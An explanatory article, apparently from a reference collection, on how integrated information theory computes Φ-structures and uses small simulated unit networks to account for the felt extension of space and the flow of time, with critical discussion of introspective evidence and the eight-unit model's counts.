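# How integrated information theory explains the feel of space and the flow of time

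## What a Φ-structure is and how it is computed

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators have been developing since the early 2000s. Two of its applications concern why even a blank sky feels spread out, and why a melody feels as if it were passing, with the last few notes still present but slipping away. The theory offers the same kind of explanation for both feelings, a structure of causes and effects that a researcher can compute from a physical system's parts, connections and present state.

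Haun and Tononi (2019) worked this out for space in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) did the same for time in *Why does time feel the way it does?*, a preprint later published in *iScience* in 2025. They chose space and time partly because introspection can break these experiences into parts to some extent, whereas the blue of the sky just seems blue. Each paper compares a description of how space or time feels with the structure computed from a short row of simulated units, so the comparison depends heavily on how that structure is computed.

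### Five properties and an identity

Tononi's group starts from experience and works towards the brain. They take the existence of experience to be beyond doubt, since doubting it is itself an experience. They list five further properties, the "axioms", which they take to hold of every conceivable experience. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, illustrate them with the sight of one's own bedroom. Every experience is intrinsic, meaning that it exists for the one who has it. It is specific, meaning that it is one particular experience out of a vast number of possible ones. It is unitary, so the left and right sides of the room belong to a single experience. It is definite, so it includes the whole visual field but nothing behind the head. It is also structured, with distinguishable parts, such as a hand and a book, and relations between them, such as the hand lying on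 the book.

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) considered space and time as axioms but left them out, because one can conceive of experiences without them and because, they add, people have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs. Extendedness therefore has to come from the way a particular structure is organised, not from the axioms.

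Each axiom has a physical counterpart, called a "postulate". In the narrow sense used here, a thing exists physically if it can affect something and be affected by something, as an observer could establish by manipulating it and watching. According to the postulates, a system that supports experience must have specific causes and effects within itself. It must have them as a whole and over a definite set of units, and subsets of those units must have causes and effects of their own.

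The theory's central claim, according to Albantakis and colleagues, is that an experience is identical to the Φ-structure (pronounced "phi-structure") that a system meeting the postulates has in its current state. Every feature of how the experience feels must correspond one to one to a feature of that structure, "with no additional ingredients". Tononi and Boly summarize this as "quality is structure." The Φ-structure is meant as an objective description of the same thing that the subject has from the inside. The group offers this identity as an inference to a good explanation, not as something proved. The accounts of space and time are its most developed applications to particular qualities.

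Integrated information theory identifies an experience with a Φ-structure, and a Φ-structure belongs to a system in one state. The feeling that time flows therefore cannot come from the system passing through several states. Comolatti and colleagues accept this consequence and hold that experienced time is a structure rather than a process.

### From a table of probabilities to a complex

The calculation starts with a substrate, a set of units that each have a few possible states, which are ON and OFF in both papers. The researcher puts the whole set into each of its possible states in turn, because a system left to run may never visit some of them, and records the probability of every state at the next step in a table called the transition probability matrix. Three two-state units have eight joint states, so their table has 64 entries, while the table for eight units has 65,536. Mass, charge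 and the laws of physics have no further role once the table is complete, so two substrates with the same units, table and current state have the same Φ-structure, whatever they are made of.

The next task is to find which units belong together. Take some candidate set and treat everything outside it as background. The calculation then looks for the next state that the present state does most to bring about, scoring each possibility by

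p × log₂(p / q)

where p is the probability of that next state given the present one, and q is its probability averaged over all possible present states. The logarithm registers how far the present state raises the probability above chance. The factor p in front lowers the score when the influence spreads over many outcomes. Suppose a unit will be ON with probability 0.9, against 0.5 by chance. The score is 0.9 × log₂(1.8), about 0.76 "intrinsic bits". Now add a second unit that behaves like a tossed coin. Both probabilities halve, their ratio stays the same, and the score falls to 0.38. Units over which a system has no control therefore cost it something, which is one reason why larger sets do not automatically win. A parallel calculation, run backwards with Bayes' rule, finds the most strongly implicated past state.

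The next step tests whether the set is unified. The calculation cuts the set into parts, replaces the severed connections with random noise, and scores the loss by the same formula, with the probability after the cut in place of q. It does this for the cause and for the effect and keeps the smaller value. Of all possible cuts, it uses the one with the smallest loss relative to the number of connections the cut could have severed. The loss across that cut is the system integrated information, φs. The set is irreducible if φs is greater than zero.

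Among overlapping sets of units, the one with the highest φs is the complex, IIT's candidate for a conscious entity. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three units, A, B and C. The pair AB has a φs of 0.17, all three together have 0.13, and A alone has 0.04, so AB is the complex. C interacts with the pair but counts as background, and the set of all three, though integrated, is not an entity in its own right. Small differences in φs can therefore determine what counts as conscious, which makes the result sensitive to details of the model. Neither grid paper makes this comparison for its own network. Haun and Tononi omit the calculation of irreducibility for the system as a whole, and Comolatti and colleagues assume that their row of units is part of a larger complex.

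Cuts are directional, so a cut can remove what a part receives from the rest of the system, what it sends, or both. A system in which influence runs only one way is therefore not integrated. Suppose A affects B, but B cannot affect A, directly or through other units. One permissible cut removes the connections from B to A. Since there are none, every probability stays the same, the ratio inside the logarithm is 1, and φs is zero. The same is true of a network of any size that runs from input to output without feedback, or that has a group of units that only sends or only receives. Albantakis and colleagues reason that units are not truly part of a system if they cannot affect the rest of it or the rest cannot affect them.

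The result depends on the missing route back, not on the direction of single links. In a ring of six units, each copying the one before it, all links point the same way around, but every unit can reach every other, and the ring is a complex with a φs of 1.74. The result also doesn't rule out the rows that Comolatti and colleagues use for time, because links in those rows run both ways and are only stronger in one direction.

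### Distinctions and relations

After a complex has been identified, the next step is to examine its subsets. This step is the "unfolding" itself, and it yields the Φ-structure. A complex of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets, including the single units and the whole complex, so a complex of eight units has 255. Each subset, in its current state, is a candidate mechanism.

To find a mechanism's effect, the calculation replaces all other influences with noise and considers every set of units the mechanism might affect, called a purview. For each purview, it finds the state that the mechanism does most to bring about, then separates mechanism and purview in every permitted way and records the smallest loss that any of these cuts causes. The purview for which this smallest loss is largest is the mechanism's effect. The same search among past states gives its cause. The smaller of the cause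 and effect values is the mechanism's integrated information, φd. If units A and B together do no more to a purview than each does separately, the pair has no irreducible effect there.

A mechanism and its cause and effect form a distinction if the mechanism's φd is above zero and the states in its cause and effect agree with those of the complex as a whole.

Distinctions alone do not amount to an arrangement. Albantakis and colleagues show this with three units, a, b and c. If the system's mechanisms have effects on each unit singly and on all three jointly, each single effect overlaps only the joint one, so nothing places b between a and c. If the system also has mechanisms with effects on the pairs ab and bc, but none for ac, the two pairs overlap at b, and the six effects have seventeen overlaps instead of three. The order a, b, c is now given by which effects overlap. Both grid papers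 use this device on a larger scale.

IIT's term for such an overlap is a relation. It exists when causes or effects of several distinctions share at least one unit in the same state. The overlap may be between two causes, two effects or a cause and an effect, and a pair of distinctions can overlap in up to nine such combinations. A single distinction can also have a relation to itself, if its own cause and effect share units. The integrated information of a relation, φr, comes from three steps. For each distinction in the relation, divide its φd by the number of different units in its cause and effect taken together, which gives an average per unit. Multiply this by the number of different units in all the overlaps of that relation. Then take the smallest result among the distinctions:

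φr = minimum over distinctions of (φd / n) × k

Here n is the number of units in the distinction and k is the size of the overlap. A unit that appears in both the cause and the effect counts once towards n if its state is the same in both, and twice if the states differ. A relation's φr can never exceed the smallest φd among its distinctions. For example, suppose one distinction's cause and effect both cover units C and D, and another's both cover C, D and E. All the units are OFF, and each distinction has a φd of 0.6. The distinctions share two units, so the first contributes 0.6 / 2 × 2 = 0.6 and the second 0.6 / 3 × 2 = 0.4. φr is the smaller value, 0.4.

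These are the definitions of IIT 4.0, which Comolatti and colleagues use. Haun and Tononi wrote earlier and calculated relations differently. They searched for the overlap with the highest irreducibility and summed the contributions of the distinctions, whereas the later formula takes the minimum. The values in the two papers therefore cannot be compared directly, but both papers argue mainly from which distinctions exist and how they overlap.

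The Φ-structure is all the distinctions and relations together. The sum of their φ values is Φ, which the theory equates with the amount of consciousness. Φ can differ widely from φs, and complexes can differ greatly in how rich their structures are. The ring of six copying units has only single-unit distinctions, few relations and a Φ of 7.65. Albantakis and colleagues compare it with a six-unit lattice whose units have varied connections. The lattice has 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452.

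The models of space and time are so small because the calculation grows very quickly with the number of units. Six units could in principle have about nine billion billion relations, and the number of possible cuts and purviews also grows steeply. Nobody can carry out the full calculation for a piece of cortex, so any claim about the brain is an extrapolation from a handful of units. Introspection is also limited, since Grasso, Juel and colleagues (2024) hold in *Glossary of IIT Terms* that it never reaches a single distinction. Even the smallest dot one can pick out in the visual field, they say, corresponds to a whole set of distinctions.

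### Grain, and silent units

So far we have taken the units as given. In a brain they might be neurons, groups of neurons, or molecules, and the interval between one state and the next might be a microsecond or a second. Under IIT, only one choice of units and interval is correct for any complex. A larger unit consists of several smaller ones plus a rule that maps their joint states to its own, such as "ON if at least half of them fire". It qualifies only if it is more integrated than anything one could build from its own parts. The correct grain is the combination of qualifying units and interval that gives the whole system the highest φs. Tononi and Boly add that other levels of description, however useful to a neuroscientist, contribute nothing to the experience.

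A recent revision makes the choice of grain matter more. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, argue that a system must also leave itself alternatives, which they measure by −log₂ p. A unit that copies its own state with certainty used to get the top score of 1. It now gets zero, because p, the probability of that state, is 1 and no other state is open to it. At a p of 0.9, the new term is about 0.15, and the score cannot exceed it. A system that is perfectly deterministic at one grain therefore has a φs of zero at that grain. It may still score above zero at a coarser grain, because many small-scale configurations can realise the same large-scale state and so supply the missing alternatives.

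Every calculation described here depends on what units could do as well as on what they are doing, so an inactive unit differs from an inactivated one. An inactive unit is OFF but could have been ON, and its state has causes and effects like any other. An inactivated unit is stuck at OFF, as if a drug or a lesion had disabled it, and has no causes or effects because it has no alternative state. Albantakis and colleagues compared the two in a network of five units. With all units working and the fifth ON, the network had 23 distinctions and a Φ of 22.26. Switching the fifth unit OFF left the number of distinctions at 23 and lowered Φ somewhat. Fixing it at OFF shrank the complex to four units, with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.35, although a recording of the five units' activity at that instant would have looked the same whether the fifth was inactive or inactivated. By the same logic, a network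 in which no unit is firing can still have a rich Φ-structure, and Haun and Tononi therefore model empty space as a grid with every unit OFF.

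## What introspection says about space and the passing present

To test whether an experience matches a Φ-structure, researchers first have to describe the experience as a set of parts and relations. Haun and Tononi do this for visual space in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, and Comolatti and colleagues do it for the passing present. Both groups introspect, report what they find, and expect readers to find the same. They ran no experiment or survey for this step, so the computed models have to match descriptions that readers can check against their own experience and dispute.

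### Spots in the night sky

Haun and Tononi begin with the night sky, which they treat as a flat canvas. One can pick out a "spot" anywhere on it, as small as a single star or as large as the whole firmament. A spot need not contain anything bright. They argue that if a light comes on in a dark patch of sky, a dark spot of that size must already have been there. They also hold that the canvas would feel extended in much the same way whatever its colour, and that the body feels extended too, whether one feels touch or pressure on it.

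The left two thirds of the sky is one spot, and the right two thirds is another. Each spot overlaps itself, which Haun and Tononi call reflexivity. This property separates space from time. The two spots share the middle third of the sky, which is also a spot (connection). Together they make up the whole sky, which is also a spot (fusion). Each contains the middle third and lies within the whole sky (inclusion).

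Tononi's group claims that this works everywhere. Any spot partly overlaps some other spot, and their overlap and union are also spots. Any spot is also the overlap of two larger spots and the union of two smaller ones. The only exceptions are the whole canvas, which has nothing larger around it, and the points, which have nothing smaller inside them. The group calls inclusion, connection and fusion together "extendedness". Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) restate the four properties in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* and take them to be true of every conceivable spatial experience. That is a strong claim to rest on introspection, and the paper is not independent support, because Tononi's group wrote it too.

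The other familiar features of space follow from how spots include, overlap or join one another. Suppose the sky's smallest parts were four strips, a, b, c and d from left to right, and every unbroken run of strips was a spot. There would be ten spots: four single strips, three pairs, two triples and the whole.

The region of a spot is the set of all spots it includes. The region of abc is a, b, c, ab, bc and abc. The location of a spot is the set of all spots that include it, much as a postal address places a house in a street, a town and a country. The location of bc is bc, abc, bcd and abcd. The size of a spot is the number of spots in its region, so abc has size six. The boundary of a spot is the set of the smallest spots that connect to it. The boundary of abc is only cd, on the right, because the sky ends on the left. The whole sky has no boundary. Haun and Tononi think this is correct,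 because nobody sees a further space surrounding the visual field. The distance between two spots is the smallest spot that includes both, so the distance from a to c is abc.

These definitions rank things as larger or smaller and nearer or farther, but their values are not proportional to length. Runs of one, two, three and four strips have sizes of 1, 3, 6 and 10, so doubling a run from two strips to four more than triples its size. Haun and Tononi mention a more precise measure, the number of ways to break a spot down into points, but they do not try to account for the ordinary judgment that one thing looks twice as long as another.

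### Moments in a melody

Comolatti and colleagues use the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, three short Gs and a long E flat, as an example. When the E flat arrives, the listener hears it now, but the three Gs are still present, displaced towards what the authors call the "then". The silence before the first G has dropped out of experience and could return only as a memory. The listener may also have a fainter sense of the note to come.

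A moment is any stretch of this present, from an instant, the shortest stretch one can distinguish, to the whole present. One G is a moment, and so is a pause, or two notes with a pause between them. Silence also has moments, just as a dark sky has spots. John Cage's silent piece *4′33″* is an example. Unlike spots, moments are directed. Each seems to point away from itself, from the now towards the then, so experienced time runs in the opposite direction to clock time.

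If we number the four notes 1 to 4 and treat each as an instant for simplicity, the whole phrase, 1234, includes both 234 and 123. It shares its ending with 234, which is called forward inclusion, and its beginning with 123, which is called backward inclusion. The moments 123 and 234 overlap in another moment, 23, and this relation is called directed connection. The overlap comes at the end of 123 and the start of 234, so 123 is the predecessor and 234 the successor, and their order cannot be reversed. The two also join to make 1234, which is called directed fusion. According to Comolatti and colleagues, fusion explains the fullness of the present, which does not come in fragments. A moment that reaches the now has no successor, and one that reaches back to the then has no predecessor.

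As with space, further properties follow. The period of a moment is the set of moments it includes, and its temporal location is the set of moments that include it. Its boundary is its shortest predecessor and its shortest successor. Duration and interval are the intended counterparts of size and distance, but they match only loosely. Duration is the number of instants in a moment, so four instants last exactly twice as long as two, whereas size is the number of all the spots inside a spot. The interval between two moments is the shortest moment that connects to both, whereas the distance between two spots contains them both. For example, the interval between moments 12 and 34 is 23.

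Much of this description would also fit a row of houses read from left to right. The houses have predecessors and successors, and stretches of the row share a beginning or an end. The difference in feel between a flow and a row must therefore come from directedness, but the account of directedness is more an image, an arrow pointing away from the now, than an analysis.

According to the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, several authors deny that experience includes any sense of time passing. He accepts that this sense is elusive, but argues that ordinary experience must contain something that deep meditation and psychedelic drugs disturb, because the ordinary sense of time breaks down in those states. This is a reasonable argument that a feeling of passage exists, but it is not evidence that the feeling consists of moments with directed relations, because a person could just as well lose a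 simple feeling without parts.

Introspection is also a poor guide to how long the present lasts. Comolatti and colleagues list estimates of 300 milliseconds, 750 milliseconds, about three seconds, and the 12 seconds that William James thought possible, depending on the criterion. The choice affects their own example, because the three Gs take about four tenths of a second at Beethoven's metronome marking and would not fit in full within a present of 300 milliseconds. Researchers measure the instant indirectly, for example by the longest gap at which two successive stimuli still seem simultaneous or the rate at which a flickering light looks steady. These measures give 10 to 60 milliseconds.

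### Why space and time, and not colour or pain

Philosophers usually illustrate the puzzle of consciousness with colour or pain. Haun and Tononi think extendedness, the way space feels spread out, is just as puzzling. But when we introspect on a blue sky, we can at least pick out a left part, a right part and a middle that both share, whereas we find nothing comparable in its blue.

Comolatti and colleagues use attention to explain why the structure of space is easier to introspect than that of colour. Higher areas of the brain send connections back to the areas that map the visual field, and these are precise enough to make the neurons for one patch more excitable but not those for the next. A person can therefore alter the experience of space a little at a time and observe what changes. According to the theory, colour should have a structure too, but we can't control the circuits behind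 it as precisely. An experimenter might still reveal that structure with drugs or electrical stimulation. The researchers place time in between, because attention moves from one thing to the next at a limited speed, and part of a melody may be gone before attention reaches it.

This is a hypothesis about the brain, and the contrast it explains is less sharp than it sounds. Most people can tell a colour's hue from its brightness, so colour also has a sort of internal structure. Haun and Tononi credit James as one of the few to have treated felt space as a problem, yet he thought extendedness was a primitive feeling, like pain. Evidently, not everyone who attends carefully to experience finds that space is made up of spots.

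### What the descriptions leave out

The largest omission is depth. Most scenes look deep, but Haun and Tononi leave open whether experienced space has two dimensions, three or something in between. They suggest that depth might be a local quality of each spot, much like its colour. Sensorimotor theorists, as Cavedon-Taylor (2018) describes their view in *Sensorimotor expectations and the visual field*, instead hold that objects look three-dimensional partly because we expect their appearance to change in certain ways as we move. Critics have argued against this view, but if it is right, adding a third dimension to the canvas would not be enough, because the experience would also have to include those expectations.

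The visual field also seems to have a centre from which one looks out. Haun and Tononi do not derive this centre, but suggest that links to the brain's maps of the body might supply it. Similarly, we feel located in the now rather than in the middle of the present. Comolatti and colleagues conjecture that the units responsible for the now have denser connections to areas that drive action. In both proposals, the centre would come from something other than the properties that define extension and flow.

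Vision scientists disagree about whether the space we see is fixed to the outside world or moves with the eyes, though both sides appeal to what anyone can notice by moving their eyes. The world seems to stay where it is when the eyes turn, and Haun and Tononi report that Golomb and Kanwisher take this to mean that we experience space in the coordinates of the outside world. Haun and Tononi reply that this mistakes a stable world for a stable visual field. As the eyes turn left, the field gains a strip on the left and loses one on the right.

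Researchers also disagree about the geometry of visual space. Some have found it largely Euclidean, others spherical or hyperbolic, and others that it varies with distance from the centre of gaze, attention and the task. The four properties don't distinguish between these geometries, because patches on a flat sheet, a ball or a saddle can all include, connect and fuse. Haun and Tononi say we should expect such variety if felt space depends on the detailed connections in each person's cortex. They may be right, but an account that fits all of these results gains little support from any of them. A more specific test is whether space feels contracted where the cortex devotes fewer neurons to it. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes how to test this with measured comparisons instead of free introspection.

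Another objection is that relations of overlap and inclusion are the wrong kind of description. *Qualities, subjectivity and spatial extension*, which does not start from IIT, argues that the relation between an object and the space around it "cannot be merely topological". It holds that the whole field takes part in this relation and that the region outside an object behaves differently from the region inside. The definition of a spot does not capture this, because a patch of sky includes its parts in the same way whether or not it stands out as a figure against a background. The paper's proposed mechanism, a weak force field that electromagnetic activity in the brain might help produce, is far more speculative than its observation about objects and the space around them.

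Comolatti and colleagues use "flow" only for the sense of moments fleeing away, and deliberately leave out how fast time seems to pass. That speed cannot easily be inferred from duration. *Three forms of temporal disorientation*, a study of personal reports from the Covid-19 restrictions, cites experiments in which one was disrupted while the other was not. In the reports, people described time as passing more slowly or more quickly, and 11% of the reports about passage described both, but nobody mentioned trouble judging how long things took. These people were describing a period of their lives rather than the second or so of the present, so the finding may not apply to the present. Still, it suggests that the speed of time is a feeling in its own right, which a full description would have to include.

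Continuity is another gap in IIT's account. Before the paper on time appeared, Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan objected in *In search of lost time* that IIT's account of experience was incomplete because it neglected continuity, flow and extent. IIT now addresses flow and extent through moments and their relations, but these all lie within a single present, so they do not describe how one present seems to run on into the next.

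### Looking for spots in a blank field

Few people looking at a blank wall would report countless overlapping spots, and Haun and Tononi do not expect them to. They argue that the words "blank canvas" are enough to describe the experience only because the listener already knows what space feels like. Explaining extendedness from scratch would require mentioning a huge number of parts and relations.

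A reader can check this only a few spots at a time. Someone looking at two overlapping patches of wall can attend to the part they share, but it is much harder to know whether that part belonged to the experience before they attended to it. The check may be like opening a refrigerator to find out whether the light inside is always on. Haun and Tononi's argument that a light cannot appear from nowhere doesn't settle this. If a light can appear anywhere and be seen as being there, the visual system must be able to register lights at every place, but it doesn't follow that each dark place was already a separate part of the experience.

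Attention is also too coarse to pick out single distinctions. In their small model, for example, Haun and Tononi simulated attention by making four neighbouring units slightly more excitable. This affected twelve distinctions, belonging to the four units and various combinations of them, along with the relations that bind these distinctions to everything else. Haun and Tononi therefore say that introspection can confirm the match between experience and Φ-structure only for whole groups of distinctions, and that they infer the match for single distinctions as the best explanation.

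They support the inference by showing that if single distinctions include, connect and fuse, then groups of them do too. But we observe the groups through introspection and have to infer the single distinctions from them. Other fine structures might produce the same coarse pattern, and the description of the night sky does not rule them out. This does not make the inference bad, since physicists also infer parts they cannot see, but its strength depends on how well the theory does elsewhere.

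Introspection is also difficult because nobody can experience space by itself. Haun and Tononi acknowledge that the canvas always has some colour, and that a person who looks for spots sees them as instances of the concept "spot". They reason that the colour and the concept can vary while the spatial properties stay the same. This is plausible for colour but less clear for the concept, because someone who has just learned to look for overlapping spots can no longer judge neutrally whether they were already there.

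### Is vision rich or sparse?

Countless spots in a blank field would make even the plainest visual experience very rich, but many researchers think that vision is much poorer than it seems, and that we experience a few details together with a summary of the rest. Haun and Tononi (2025), in *The unfathomable richness of seeing*, argue against this view by distinguishing three levels of visual experience. The top level consists of objects and scenes that we recognise, such as a face. The middle level consists of groupings of features, such as the curves and edges that make up the face. The bottom level is the spatial field, with its spots and their relations. They argue that we can't see an object without seeing the groupings that compose it, or see those groupings without seeing the field they lie in. If so, we see a great deal that we can never use, report or remember.

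The argument depends on what "see" means. Haun and Tononi need the claim that the lower levels are part of what it is like to see a face. This is stronger than the uncontroversial claim that the visual system has to process edges and positions to recognise one. An opponent will say that much of this processing is unconscious and that only its result enters experience. Haun and Tononi can point out that a face always appears somewhere, with a certain size and shape. The opponent can accept that and still doubt that "somewhere" requires the full set of spots.

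Some philosophers defend this sort of indefiniteness. Yetter-Chappell's *Low-Res Consciousness* discusses sparse experience, which leaves open details that one might expect it to settle. A standard illustration is the speckled hen. One can see that a hen has many speckles without experiencing it as having any particular number of them. The experience of a blank sky might likewise have a definite feeling of spread but no definite set of overlapping parts. If experience can be indefinite in this way, the fact that it feels extended does not by itself show that it contains all the spots that an extended thing contains.

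The experimental case for sparseness rests on how badly people judge their own vision. Cohen, Feibes and Shanahan (2025), in *Observers overestimate how much they see across the visual field*, asked people to predict how far from the centre of gaze they could still tell, among other things, Taylor Swift's face from Margot Robbie's, a big object from a small one, or a fully colourful scene from one with faded edges. Tests showed that people had overestimated these abilities. This weakens arguments that rely on casual impressions of richness. It bears less directly on spots, since a person who cannot say whose face is in the corner of the eye may still see a patch of a certain size in a certain place. The test with big and small objects is the most relevant to the spatial field, and people overestimated their performance on it too.

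In an earlier study led by Cohen, people failed to notice that colour had disappeared from the outer part of their visual field. One reading is that they had never experienced colour there. *An embarrassment of richnesses* rejects that inference as begging the question. People might experience colour throughout the field and still fail to notice when it disappears from both the picture and their experience, because their attention is too narrow. That reply is fair, but it creates a problem for Haun and Tononi. If people can be so wrong about whether their experience has changed, their reports are also weak evidence for its structure.

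Overconfidence may not fully explain why peripheral vision seems rich. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (2026), a review, accepts that sharpness, sensitivity to contrast and the ability to tell colours apart decline away from the centre of gaze, but argues that the periphery still looks rich because perceptual processes extend what the eye samples at the centre outwards and draw on prior knowledge. The richness would then lie in how things look, not only in people's beliefs about how they look. But most of this evidence concerns colour and detail, and a visual field could be rich in both without having the particular relations that Haun and Tononi describe.

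Better methods might narrow the dispute. Haun and Tononi had already argued in 2017, with Koch and Tsuchiya, that researchers underestimate the richness of visual experience. *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya*, a set of commentaries on that article, includes the suggestion that new methods would considerably support everyday introspection if they uncovered more richness than standard tests of perception do. The outcome would also matter for the search for consciousness in the brain. *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience* proposes that a brain system can underlie our experience of colours only if it represents a colour in every part of the visual field where we experience one. To apply that test, researchers need to know how far the experienced field extends. It appears to fill most or all of the area from which the eyes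 receive information, but the paper stresses the word "appears".

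## The computed model of space: a row of eight linked units

*Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* models a single line through the visual field as a row of eight simulated units, labelled A to H. Haun and Tononi needed a network small enough to unfold completely but wired a little like the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. They unfolded the network with PyPhi, a free software package for IIT calculations, to see whether its distinctions include, connect and fuse the way spots seem to.

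### The row and its rule

Each unit is either ON or OFF. It has a link to itself with a weight of 1 and a link from each immediate neighbour with a weight of ¼, so the end units, A and H, receive one link fewer than the others. To find what a unit will do next, add up the weights of its links from units that are now ON, call the sum x, and calculate

p(ON) = x⁵ / (¼ + x⁵)

Haun and Tononi call the ¼ a threshold, although with this formula a unit is equally likely to be ON or OFF when x is about 0.76. A unit away from the ends has the following chances of being ON at the next step.

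| Unit now | No neighbour ON | One neighbour ON | Both neighbours ON |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | 0 | 0.004 | 0.111 |
| ON | 0.800 | 0.924 | 0.968 |

A unit's next state depends much more on its own current state than on its neighbours' states, so the row tends to stay as it is. The neighbours' influence is small, but without it the model would be eight separate units.

In the main calculation all eight units are OFF, to model an empty canvas. The sum x is then zero for every unit, so none can switch ON until something outside the row activates it. A silent row can still have a Φ-structure, but this choice is hard to reconcile with the newest version of the theory. Mayner and colleagues require a system to have more than one possible next state, and a row that is certain to stay OFF has only one. Taken by itself, the row would have a system integrated information of zero, though a little spontaneous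 activity in the units could raise that value.

Haun and Tononi say they chose these weights and this curve because the resulting structure was especially clear and easy to describe. They report that other link strengths, numbers of neighbours and rules gave qualitatively the same result, but they don't show those runs. In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021) later got a spatial structure from a row of seven units with neighbour links of only 0.075, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one set of numbers.

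### One pair of units, step by step

One candidate mechanism is units C and D, both OFF. Only B can still influence C at the next step. The calculation treats B as equally likely to be ON or OFF, and gives a probability of 0.998 that C will be OFF.

There are three ways to cut this mechanism from its purview. Cutting the link from D to C replaces D's input to C with a coin toss, too, and lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.970. This makes a difference of 0.998 × log₂(0.998 / 0.970), or 0.041. Cutting C's link to itself makes a difference of about 0.81, and cutting both links about 0.90. The cut that makes the least difference sets the value, so C and D together have an integrated effect of 0.041 on C.

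The mechanism CD has a larger effect when its purview is C and D together. Both will be OFF at the next step with a probability of 0.996. The least damaging cut separates C from D, leaving each with only its link to itself, and lowers the probability to 0.941. This gives the effect a value of 0.081, twice as large as before because the cut severs two neighbour links instead of one. Adding E to the purview reduces the value for the same cut to 0.046. E's next state depends mostly on E itself, which is not part of the mechanism, so the probability that all three will be OFF is only about 0.57. The effect of the mechanism CD is therefore "C and D OFF".

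*Mechanism Integrated Information* (Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) gives the full reasoning behind this measure, which Haun and Tononi used before it was published. Barbosa and colleagues hold that only one measure meets the requirements they derive from the theory's postulates. They also forbid cuts that leave the whole mechanism connected to part of its purview. A mechanism of one unit can't be split, so the only cut allowed separates it from its entire purview.

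The cause of CD is also "C and D OFF", with a value of 0.052, but here the cut raises the probability instead of lowering it. Given that both units are OFF now, the probability that both were OFF a step earlier is about 0.79. After the cut, the calculation infers each unit's past from that unit alone and gives about 0.83. The link between C and D therefore makes the inferred past less probable. The value is still positive because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference, which would otherwise be negative. Barbosa and colleagues contrast this with communication, where a signal is informative only if it makes the correct message more probable.

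The distinction gets the smaller of the two values, 0.052, because a mechanism must have both a cause and an effect to exist for the system, and the weaker of the two limits its causal power within the system.

### Which sets of units count

Haun and Tononi repeated this for all 255 candidate mechanisms and found 133 distinctions. The other 122 sets are reducible to their parts.

*Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), an outside account of the model, gives a simpler rule for which sets of units count. Under this rule, an unbroken set counts because dividing it always cuts a link, whereas a set with a gap doesn't count because it can be divided at the gap without cutting one. The paper also correctly points out that one can work out which sets will count from the wiring, without computing Φ. But its rule gives the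 wrong number of sets, because a row of eight has only 36 unbroken ones.

The remaining 97 distinctions have gaps. C and E, for example, are not linked to each other, but both link to D, so together they constrain D in a way that neither does alone. A and D are too far apart to do this, since A influences only itself and B, while D influences C, D and E. Counting every set with no gap longer than one unit gives exactly 133 for a row of eight. This rule also fits Haun and Tononi's description of the mechanisms as made up of adjacent or nearly adjacent units.

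CDE, BDE and CDF all have their cause and effect over the same three units, C, D and E, so the structure contains several copies of what should be one spot. It also contains a few distinctions whose purviews have gaps, such as B and D without C. The description of the night sky gives no reason to expect duplicate spots or spots with holes, and introspection is too coarse to show whether experience contains them.

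The relations far outnumber the 133 distinctions. Haun and Tononi count 7,976 second-order relations, which bind two distinctions, and more than 870,000 third-order relations, which bind three. They describe each third-order relation in their diagram as a single face joining three distinctions, but 133 distinctions form only 383,306 trios. At least some trios must therefore have several relations, presumably because causes and effects can overlap in different combinations. The counts give a sense of scale, but the argument does not depend on them.

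It does depend on the pattern of overlaps, because only the researcher has the letters A to H. Haun and Tononi note that a unit has no label within the system. Only relations establish that the D in one distinction's effect is the same unit as the D in another's cause, and only they can put the units in order.

### How the distinctions fit together

The cause and effect of CDE, for example, each overlap both the cause and effect of DEF at D and E. The pair shows connection because DE is itself a distinction, and anything in the structure that overlaps both CDE and DEF also overlaps DE. It shows fusion because the union, CDEF, is also a distinction, and anything that overlaps CDEF also overlaps CDE, DEF or both. CDEF includes CDE, which includes DE, which includes D. This order never reverses, and whatever includes CDE also includes everything that CDE includes.

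CDE also passes the test in the other direction, because it is the overlap of two larger distinctions, BCDE and CDEF, and the union of two smaller ones, CD and DE. Haun and Tononi then derive other properties of space, such as boundary and distance, in the same way as for spots.

Reflexivity holds throughout the row because every distinction overlaps itself to some extent. The cause and effect cover the same units in 115 of the 133 distinctions, differ by one unit in 16, and differ by two units in the other two.

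The paper's counts for extendedness don't fully agree. The text lists 117 extended distinctions, one "total" distinction that covers the whole row, and 16 others, which adds up to 134. The accompanying figure shows 133: 81 distinctions that extend both up to larger ones and down to smaller ones, 36 that extend in only one direction, and 16 that don't connect to any others. The 117 is therefore the sum of 81 and 36, and it already includes the total distinction. The text also gives 118 as the number of distinctions that satisfy connection, one more than in the figure.

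Of the 133 distinctions, 81 (61%) have the full property in both directions. The other 52 fall short in some way, whereas the only exceptions in the description of the night sky were the whole canvas and the points. Much of this is an effect of the row's small size. The 16 unconnected distinctions cover one unit each and can stand for points. Distinctions over two units, such as CD, extend only upwards, because the single units C and D don't overlap and so can't fuse in the required sense. At the ends of the row, an unbroken spot such as ABC cannot be the overlap of two larger unbroken spots that only partly overlap, because every larger spot that contains it also starts at A. A two-dimensional sheet avoids this, since one of the larger spots can bulge upwards and the other downwards. The share of exceptions should fall in a longer row or a sheet, but Haun and Tononi did not compute it for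 either.

### Scrambled links and missing levels

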